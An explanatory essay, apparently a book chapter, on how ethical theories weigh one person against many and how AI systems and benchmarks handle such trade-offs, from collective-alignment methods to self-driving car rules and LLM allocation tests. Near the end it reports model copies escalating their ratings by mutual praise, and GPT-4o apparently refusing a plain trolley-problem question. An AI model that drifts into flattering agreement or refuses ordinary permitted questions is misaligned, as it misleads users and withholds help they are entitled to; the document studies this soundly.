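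To find common ground, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it, so that a larger group couldn't get its way simply by outvoting a smaller one. Suppose one of two groups contains 80% of the participants. If 90% of that group and 40% of the other support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 70% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support has less support overall, at 68%, but a higher score, at 0.42.

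The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. The new model did about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's list on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and showed less bias across nine social categories. The two groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, so neither position became a principle. A method that keeps only what both groups support will tend to leave out the conflicts where a system most needs guidance.

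Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that valid norms are those people could accept after open discussion. The system combines simulation with real votes:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
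2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

In the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority's position. However, the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was based on a mistake. It is also easier for people to agree on a statement than on a timetable that means someone loses a visit.

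In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot answers and explain their choices. Its report, *Collective alignment*, compared their views with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed, but the company decided which ones.

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) present a method for producing a short set of statements that gives each large enough group space in proportion to its size. They prove that a version of this guarantee still holds when a language model is only approximately right about what people would support. The set shows disagreement better than a single consensus statement does, but someone still has to turn it into a decision.

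### Whose simulated voice counts?

A simulation can be wrong about the people in it. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, review evidence that negotiators overestimate how strong their arguments are and how far others will agree with them, and often misunderstand the other side even after talking to them. An AI system may not share these biases, but it could have others, such as making every resident sound more agreeable than they are. A service could check by recording the scheduler's predictions, asking some of the residents afterwards, and no longer simulating those whose answers the scheduler got wrong. Levine and colleagues suggest something similar for training, with AI systems arguing on behalf of different people and a human committee accepting or rejecting the result.

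Even if an AI accurately predicted what people would agree to, they might object to not being asked. Mullen and Bauman point out that people often accept a result they would otherwise reject if the procedure was fair, and that having a say is part of what makes it fair. The third resident might resent a new timetable that a program agreed to on her behalf, even though she might have agreed to it if someone had asked her.

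Whoever designs the simulation also influences who takes part. The bargaining prompt leaves the model to list the people involved, and anyone it omits has no say. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble explaining people's moral judgements about future generations and animals, who can't negotiate. A designer could add a simulated representative for them, but would have to decide what that representative wants.

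Unequal bargaining power is a problem for simulated bargains too. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people considered the Nash solution's divisions fair, but also recognise that many of us think people with almost no bargaining power still have basic rights. Mullen and Bauman reply that a complete theory must also address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just.

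Stored rules can make this worse. Suppose the first two residents won longer visits years ago because they could threaten to hire private carers. A rule that everyone keeps last year's hours would preserve their advantage long after they had lost the money to hire them. Levine and colleagues' partial answer is that an AI system can treat a rule as the result of an earlier bargain and reopen it when circumstances change. That would work here, but not if the two residents were still rich, because a new simulation would start from the same unequal positions and reach much the same result.

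In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who also worked on the AI proposal, suggest a version based on impartial deliberation instead. The threat to hire private carers would presumably carry no weight in such deliberation, just as it would carry none behind a veil of ignorance. The designer would then need a theory of which reasons are impartial, and could no longer rely on a bargaining formula.

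*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a response to 27 commentaries on the psychological theory, accepts that they clarify the theory's limitations and revises it accordingly. In one of the commentaries, *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei question whether there will always be an agreement to find. They argue that moral views changed during the COVID-19 pandemic without converging, because group identity, confirmation bias and emotion kept people divided. The bargaining prompt in the experiment requires a "yes" or "no" on what the parties would decide, so a model can't answer that they would fail to agree. That answer would be simple to add, and a scheduler that gave it could pass the decision to a member of staff.

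## When may one person be made to bear a cost for the good of many?

People find it hardest to agree on a plan that would help nearly everyone at one person's expense. Four cases show how the three families of theory treat that person:

- A rescuer can save five people or one other person, but not all six.
- An injured worker is in agony, and helping him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching.
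- A majority dislikes something that one person does in private.
- A new kind of transport would make life easier for everyone and kill a few people, but nobody knows which ones.

| Case | Aggregate welfare | Capabilities | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lives or one | Save the five | Save the five, if the aim is for as many as possible to reach the threshold | Save the five, according to Scanlon's latest argument |
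| Agony or an interrupted match | Let him suffer if there are enough viewers | Help him | Help him |
| The majority and a private choice | Interfere if enough people mind | Leave the person alone | Leave the person alone |
| A tiny risk to everyone | Accept it if the total benefit outweighs the expected deaths | Unclear, since a threshold doesn't specify how safe people must be | Accept it if prospects are what matter, but perhaps not if outcomes are |

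The second column uses the utilitarian sum, and rules that favour the worst off sometimes disagree with it.

### Five lives or one

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others each need a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side.

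Taurek asks us to suppose that David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. Somebody urges him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one. David could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the others would lose one life, not five. Taurek thinks David may keep the drug. If so, he argues, a friend who owned it could give it to David, and there can't be a general duty to save the larger number. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five of them rather than the sixth, because he would lose less. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and nobody suffers all five losses.

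Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions whether we can infer what others may do from what David may do. By the same reasoning, if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, we may also save his arm rather than the stranger's life. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but most people would not. The obvious difference is that the man would lose his own arm, while we would lose nothing by saving the stranger. People may have special permission to avoid great sacrifices, but a hospital's allocation software wouldn't have that permission, because it has nothing to lose and no friends to protect.

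Contractualists have found it awkward to explain why a rescuer should save five people rather than one. If people may object only on their own behalf, the one person's objection to dying is as strong as anyone else's. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now thinks he was wrong to compare objections only one against one, because principles must take everybody's reasons into account. Suppose a principle allowed the rescuer to save the one, and Anna, one of the five, objects. The one person's wish to live counts against her objection. The others in her group don't make her objection stronger, but the equal wish of one of them offsets the one person's wish. Nothing then opposes Anna's own reason, so she can reasonably reject the principle, and so can each of the other four.

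Another contract theory places people behind a veil of ignorance, where each has a five-in-six chance of being in the larger group. Saving the five therefore gives everyone a better chance of survival than a coin toss. Nash's bargaining rule instead leads to a weighted lottery. The rule maximises the product of the six people's gains, which is p⁵ × (1 − p) if the five survive with probability p and survival is worth the same to everybody. This product is highest when p is 5/6, which leaves the one person a one-in-six chance.

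### The separateness of persons

Taurek's refusal to add up losses is related to a broader criticism of utilitarianism. A painful operation now can be worth having for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, as if one spectator felt everyone's pleasures and pains. But in a society, the person who suffers may get nothing in return. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons.

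Utilitarians can reply that they accept that people are separate. They add up welfare because they think each person's matters equally, and Harsanyi's theorem derives the sum from each individual's own prospects, without imagining one spectator who stands in for everyone. The objection is more convincing as a demand for justification. Someone who has to suffer for others can ask why the others' gains should count as compensation for her loss.

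In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used the separateness of persons to defend rights as side constraints. Someone trying to minimise rights violations might frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing several people. A side constraint forbids this, because it limits what we may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting other people's rights. Nozick left open whether we could override such a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

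Side constraints don't settle the drug case, because none of the six has a right to the drug and the rescuer doesn't use anyone as a means of saving the others. But side constraints would forbid killing a healthy person for organs that could save five patients. Scanlon's contractualist explanation is that if people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would get more years of life from it, nobody could feel secure in their own body. The recipients would also gain less than it seems, because they would have to pass the organ on if someone else would benefit still more. Scanlon concedes that his explanation is less certain than the conclusion most of us draw about the case.

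A programmer can implement a side constraint with the two-stage procedure that Manski describes, by excluding the forbidden options first and then choosing among the rest. This gives firmer protection than Heitzig and Potham's formula, in which enough people's gains can outweigh one person's last choice. It is also less flexible, because a constraint that forbids any risk of killing an innocent person would rule out all driving.

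Nozick also invented the utility monster. In a care home, it might be a resident who gains ten points of welfare from every hour of a carer's time, however many hours she has already had, while the others gain one. Maximizing the utilitarian sum gives her every hour. Maximizing the Nash product, measured from a baseline of zero, gives everyone equal hours, because rescaling one person's welfare doesn't change which allocation has the highest product. Maximin has the opposite problem. If one resident gains only a tenth of a point from each hour and the others gain one, maximin gives her ten times as much care as anyone else.

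### One person's agony and many people's convenience

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known case against adding up small benefits, from Scanlon's 1998 book. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has up to an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon expects readers to think that the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram, perhaps jokingly, doubts that most people would agree.

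Suppose waiting would reduce Jones's welfare from 10 to 1, and interrupting the match would reduce each viewer's from 10 to 9.99. A utilitarian would favour waiting if there are more than 900 viewers. Giving priority to the worse off raises that threshold. In the priority formula, it is about 9,000 viewers when γ is 2 and about 110 billion, far more than the world's population, when γ is 10. A designer could protect Jones by setting γ to 10, but in other decisions a small gain to someone at 1 would then count ten billion times as much as the same gain to someone at 10.

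In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who judges outcomes by how good they are should accept that enough headaches can be worse than a death. Most of us would agree that some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, and that some larger number of slightly less severe injuries is worse than those mutilations. We can continue in small steps to broken ankles, sprained ankles and finally mild headaches. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the headaches are worse than the death.

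A critic could reject one of the argument's steps, for example by holding that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms. But Norcross finds it hard to believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe. Some philosophers give up transitivity instead, but then a series of changes that each make things better could leave things worse than at the start.

Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives every year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can identify the people a lower limit would have saved. He imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. If the governor destroys the city with a hydrogen bomb before anybody can find out who survived, his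 act is no better than if he had first made a list of their names. A more important difference from Jones's case may be that people at risk from fast driving usually benefit from it too.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) argues in two steps that one person's death is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. First, one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we would expect five of them to die. Second, it is better for each of the five million to run that risk than to have the headache. The second step seems reasonable, because people often take small risks to avoid pain. A contractualist may question the first as a guide to action, because someone who is sure to die has a far stronger objection than anyone who faces a one-in-a-million risk.

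### Limited aggregation

Many people think we should add up serious claims but not trivial ones. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a principle that fits both judgements. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out as follows:

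1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger ones for more.

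The principle needs a test for when a claim is too weak to be relevant. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, reports one that Voorhoeve has used, under which a claim is irrelevant if the person who holds it could not permissibly put it ahead of the competing claim. You could not permissibly save your own finger rather than someone else's life, so a claim to keep a finger is irrelevant when a life is at stake. Similarly, a football fan could hardly insist on watching the match while Jones received electric shocks.

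Scanlon now treats Jones's case as a question of relevance too, but he doesn't think relevance depends only on how serious each harm is. The television company has led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. This gives the company a reason to schedule maintenance when few people are watching. But Jones's pain is enough to release the company from its obligation to each viewer, so there are no obligations left to add up. Scanlon admits that deciding what is relevant is itself a moral judgement, so his theory explains less than he had hoped.

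Limited aggregation gives strange results when people in the same group face harms of different severity. In Tomlin's examples, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment. The crew heads for the 100, then learns that someone in that group is dying. If we compare every claim with the strongest one present, the 100 mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe ones outweigh the single death. The crew should therefore turn round and help the ten, even though they have just learned that continuing would also save a life.

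We could instead compare each claim only with the claims on the other side. Suppose it is only slightly better to save ten people from severe impairment than to save one person from death. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's group and a billion such people to the other. The billion don't count, because their claims compete with a death, but the one person does, because that claim competes only with impairments, and it could tip the balance towards the smaller group.

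According to Hart, Joe Horton has argued that views of this kind face a "fatal dilemma". Either they give results like the one with the billion, or they allow two groups that lose separately to win when combined against the combined winners. For example, 100 mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, and one death outweighs one severe impairment. But if the strongest claim determines which other claims are relevant, eleven severe impairments outweigh the death and the 100 mild impairments combined. Hart argues that limited aggregation can survive the dilemma.

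Defenders have a better answer when the choice includes a third group. Suppose we would help 100 people with mild impairments rather than ten with severe ones. If we then find that we could save a dying person instead, we should help the ten, although nothing about the first two groups has changed. Voorhoeve and the philosopher Frances Kamm explain that it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to help people with mild impairments, but not to help people with severe ones. Tomlin finds this convincing, but he points out that it doesn't help with the lifeboat, since steering away from a dying person doesn't show her respect.

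Tomlin also thinks the principle gives little guidance on many health-care decisions, because a health service rarely has to choose between helping everyone in one group and everyone in another. A developer could still use limited aggregation to stop trivial claims from outweighing grave ones. But if the system dealt with mixed groups, the developer would need to test what happened when someone joined one of them.

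### The majority and one person's private life

Under utilitarianism, adding up welfare can also justify overriding people's choices about their own lives. Suppose a man would lose 10 points of welfare if he couldn't read a certain novel at home, and 100 neighbours who disapprove of it would each gain 0.2 if he stopped. Together they would gain 20, which is more than he would lose, so a utilitarian would favour stopping him.

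In 1970 Sen showed that respect for private choices can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to read it.

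| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Three judgements now seem reasonable:

1. Whether Prude reads a book is Prude's business. He would rather not, so it is better for nobody to read it than for Prude to.
2. Whether Lewd reads a book is Lewd's business. He would like to, so it is better for Lewd to read it than for nobody to.
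3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by Arrow's Pareto condition that is better too.

In Sen's example, Prude reads a book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does, and each outcome is worse than one of the others. If Lewd reads it, both men would rather Prude had. If Prude reads it, he has had to do something he should be free to refuse. If nobody reads it, Lewd has lost his freedom to read it. Sen proved that no method of ranking options for society can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each.

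Nozick replied that rights shouldn't be part of the ranking. Each person exercises their rights first, and society ranks only the outcomes that are still possible. Lewd then reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. They could sign a contract to swap, but enforcing it would require someone to watch what they read at home, which would defeat the point of leaving the choice to them.

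Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, which would remove the shared preference in Sen's example and the neighbours' 20 points. Sen suggested that people may themselves not want such preferences to count. Somebody still has to decide what is private, and a neighbour who objects to the smell of smoke on the stairs has a better case than one who objects to a book. Scanlon thinks social conventions partly settle where privacy begins, and that people have reason to want confidence that others won't intrude, as well as freedom from intrusion itself. AI developers who ask the public what a chatbot should discuss must similarly decide whether to count answers about what other adults should be able to read in private.

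### A tiny risk to everyone

Suppose a new transport system causes one death per million trips. A passenger would barely think about the risk of a single trip. But if people make ten million trips, we should expect ten deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. Whoever approves the system can be almost certain that it will kill someone, without knowing whom.

Small risks add up for individuals too. A person who makes two trips a day for fifty years has about a 3.6% chance of dying on one of them. Scanlon thinks contractualists should count this kind of accumulation, because the whole burden falls on one person. A developer who reports only the risk per trip makes a regular passenger's objection look weaker than it is.

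*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma. If people can object to a policy based on what actually happens to them, most public policies become hard to justify, because somebody's death is a stronger objection than anyone else's inconvenience. If they can object based only on their prospects beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

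In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argues that we should judge a policy by each person's prospects. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would probably die. Frick thinks we may choose the second, because it is a reasonable gamble for every child. If we judged by outcomes instead, a child who died could object that the first vaccine would have left the others with only a limp.

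Now suppose a genetic test shows which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect. Those children would have no chance of benefiting from it, so Frick would choose the first vaccine. About the same number of children die in both versions, and critics doubt that knowing which children would die should matter so much. Rüger argues that Frick fails to justify giving priority to identified people, and prefers an improved version of the view that judges by outcomes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve advise deciding as we would with full information, which also favours the first vaccine because we would then know that some children were going to die.

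Judging by prospects could also justify terrible policies. If doctors could cure the million children only by first performing deadly experiments on 1,000 of them, chosen by lottery, each child would have the same prospects before the draw as with the second vaccine. Frick avoids approving the experiments by requiring each step to be justifiable at the time. After the draw, the doctors couldn't justify the experiment to a child who was certain to die.

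Some philosophers look for a compromise. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers how compensation might help justify the risks people routinely impose on one another, though no one can compensate a person who has died. Bognar, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, argues that governments shouldn't rely on contractualism at all when weighing deaths in an epidemic against the damage done by a lockdown.

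Frick's view is most persuasive when the people who run a risk also share the benefits and nobody can predict who will be harmed. If a transport system were especially dangerous for wheelchair users, they could object to that risk before anyone was hurt.

### Deciding in advance what a car should do

Road traffic has always imposed small risks on almost everyone. Automation lets people decide in advance how a car will behave in a crash, whereas a human driver would have only a moment to react.

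In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property. When a crash is unavoidable, the car must not choose between people according to age, sex, or physical or mental condition. This prohibits acting on some of the preferences that the Moral Machine experiment collected. The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

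The commission prohibits weighing victims against one another but permits reducing injuries. These two rules seem to conflict, and the commission's explanation resembles Frick's argument. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the software reduces every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including that of the people who later die.

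Frick's requirement about separate steps makes this harder to apply. By the time the car swerves, its sensors may have detected a particular cyclist who would otherwise have been safe. If the swerve is a new decision, someone has to justify it to her. If it only carries out a decision the engineers made years earlier, her prospects at that time may be enough to justify the swerve. With software, it is hard to tell which of these is true, because nobody makes a fresh choice at the moment of the crash.

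Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires cars to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If a car can't avoid endangering somebody's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether the car may consider how many people are in danger.

Such emergencies are rare, but cars distribute risk all the time. When a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving away from the cyclist brings its passenger closer to the lorry. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) presents a planner for these choices. For each path the car could take, the planner estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. It then scores the paths by the total risk, how unequally the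 risk is spread and how bad things could be for the worst-off person. It also considers who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk, which works rather like a welfare floor.

In a simplified example of how the three main terms interact, all three have equal weight and the worst-case term is the highest risk that anyone faces. The path with the lowest score is chosen.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Gap | Highest | Score |
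|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| In the middle | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Near the lorry | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 21 |

The path near the lorry is dangerous for the cyclist too, because a collision could push the car back across the road. Minimising total risk alone would take the car near the cyclist, while minimising only the gap would take it near the lorry, where both people are in more danger than in the middle. Choosing the path near the lorry would be a case of levelling down. The other two terms prevent this here, but the planner would choose that path if the gap counted more than two and a half times as much as each of them.

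Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Simulations can show how different weights change the risks, but not which weights are fair. The total risk also depends on how many people are in the car. A path that lowers the risk to each of four passengers by 1 and raises a pedestrian's by 3 reduces the total, even though the one person outside the car is less safe.

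Later rules outside Germany address parts of this problem. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also forbids weighing people by personal characteristics or prioritizing the protection of people inside the car over those outside it. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve overall road safety in Great Britain.

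A change can improve overall safety while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose that for every ten million trips, automated cars reduced deaths among passengers from eight to two but increased deaths among pedestrians from two to three. Total deaths would fall from ten to five, so a utilitarian would probably welcome the change. But a pedestrian who never travels by car could object that it raised her risk without benefiting her.

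Early evidence suggests that pedestrians may benefit as well. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo was assessing its own cars, however. The distance was also too short to learn much about deaths, because American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles and would probably have caused no more than one over the same distance.

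## What do language models do when one person's interests conflict with the group's?

The engineers who program a car's path planner decide how much each risk counts, but nobody does this for a language model. How it treats one person whose interests conflict with a group's depends on its training, so researchers have to test it to find out. Most of their tests use invented cases, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested.

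### Sharing out work

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigns 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 workers, each of which is a smaller language model. The tasks are maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. Some workers solve more tasks or cost less, but every worker earns a commission for each task it gets, even if it fails. The researchers ran 63 sets of tasks, and within each set the same workers tended to do best throughout. Their formula was

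score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor shared out the tasks. It is 0 if every worker got the same number and approaches 1 if one worker got them all. Return on investment is the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost of all the attempts.

The researchers also tried four simple rules: pick a worker at random, pick whoever has had the fewest tasks, pick from the few workers with the best returns so far, or pick from the best six.

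| Mayor | Version | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | – | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: best returns | – | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mar 2025 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 0.531 | 59.38 | 29.04 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | May 2025 | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
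| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Rule: random | – | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| GPT-4o | Mar 2025 | 0.491 | 58.67 | 26.83 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 0.445 | 61.35 | 26.52 |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 0.475 | 54.51 | 24.84 |
| GPT-5 chat | Aug 2025 | 0.476 | 56.93 | 24.82 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.547 | 46.28 | 24.72 |
| Qwen3-Max preview | Sep 2025 | 0.572 | 49.18 | 24.61 |
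| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | Jul 2025 | 0.478 | 54.20 | 23.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 0.523 | 46.42 | 22.68 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 0.438 | 61.27 | 22.20 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.433 | 52.07 | 21.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Aug 2025 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
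| Rule: best six | – | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

The scores are not exactly the product of the two columns, presumably because the researchers scored each set of tasks before averaging. Elsewhere they give DeepSeek-V3.1's equality as 0.469. That figure and the one in the table add up to 1, so one of them is probably the Gini coefficient.

### Is this utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly utilitarian, putting the group's productivity first even when this causes severe inequality. The table gives this some support, since every model was more efficient than random assignment but shared the tasks less equally.

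But a mayor who put productivity first should have done far better. The rule that picks the workers with the best returns reached 122 on efficiency, and no model reached 70. In equality, 18 of the 20 models are closer to that rule than to the rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks, but all 20 are closer to the fewest-tasks rule in efficiency. The models produced a lot of inequality for rather little efficiency. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both measures, and 15 of the models scored below random assignment.

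One reason may be that some models relied too much on the workers' standard test results, which the mayor sees before the first task. The correlation between those results and the number of tasks each worker received was 0.88 for Grok 4 and 0.80 for GPT-5, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3, the top-ranked model. If a model keeps favoring workers with good test results after seeing them do mediocre work, it is misjudging who is productive, and its choices may not reflect any view about equality.

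Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to keep their explanations short. In their detailed results, eight of nine models shared the tasks less equally when limited to a single sentence, but only five became more efficient, while the other four performed worse.

The word "utilitarian" is misleading here. The benchmark treats the number of tasks a worker gets as that worker's welfare, so a task adds the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Maximising the workers' total welfare is therefore no reason to favour the strong ones. Favouring them makes sense only if the finished work benefits other people, such as the town's residents, whose welfare the benchmark doesn't measure.

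It is also unclear how much the results show about how models treat people. The mayor's instructions describe the workers' test results as those of a "model", so an attentive mayor could infer that the workers were not people. The instructions also ask for a division that is both fair and efficient without saying how much each should count, so the benchmark may mainly show how models interpret a vague request.

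More specific requests changed the result, as this explanation predicts. Shi and colleagues promised ten of the models rewards for equal distributions or threatened them with penalties for unequal ones. Either approach raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, and threats raised its equality by 0.23. Appeals to fairness as a social norm raised equality by only 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value in itself raised it by only 0.02.

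### Judging alone and in groups

A service might have several AI agents discuss a decision before making it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether discussion changes language models' moral judgements. Six models rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each model rated each case alone and again after two or three copies of it had discussed the case for six rounds.

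Models gave higher ratings in groups than alone for personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. The change was not significant for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. The shift for personal dilemmas was 0.59 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. The last column below shows how often each model would give a rating of 4 or more in a group if it did so 30% of the time alone.

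| Model | Released | Shift in log-odds | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | Apr 2025 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ 32B | Mar 2025 | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Sep 2024 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Models working alone tended to disapprove, with average ratings in personal dilemmas between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ).

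Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many. In 2025 the psychologist Marta Rokosz and colleagues attributed this only to groups giving more weight to consequences, since they cared about moral norms as much as individuals did. Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the same kind of questionnaire, which varies separately whether an act has the best consequences and whether it breaks a norm. The average result across all six models looked much like the human one, but the results for individual models did not. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more accepting of an act only when it both broke a norm and had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst consequences, which no utilitarian would approve of.

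Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their evidence is confusing. They report an overall rise in impartiality, yet their table of results by model gives negative figures for impartiality in five of the six models. It also gives positive figures for willingness to harm people as a means to an end in five of the six. If the table is right, most groups became more willing to harm people in this way but no more impartial.

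A simpler explanation is that the copies were agreeing with each other. In a published transcript, agents discuss a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will take both of a parent's children for fatal experiments unless the parent hands over one. The first agent rates handing over one child at 2. The ratings then climb to 6 as the agents praise each other's thoughtfulness, and one of them privately settles on 7. They had been instructed to aim for consensus. However, in dilemmas about harmful inaction, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting after discussion. Groups of agents also don't always favour the majority, since most of those in Deck and colleagues' experiment wanted a guaranteed minimum income.

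### The same dilemma in other words

Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much as whether a model answers alone. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 on this problem in March 2026. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and usually gave no clear answer. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. Himmelreich thinks the first question triggered a safety refusal, which is not evidence of the model's moral views. Nine days earlier, GPT-4o had answered yes to the first question 30% of the time.

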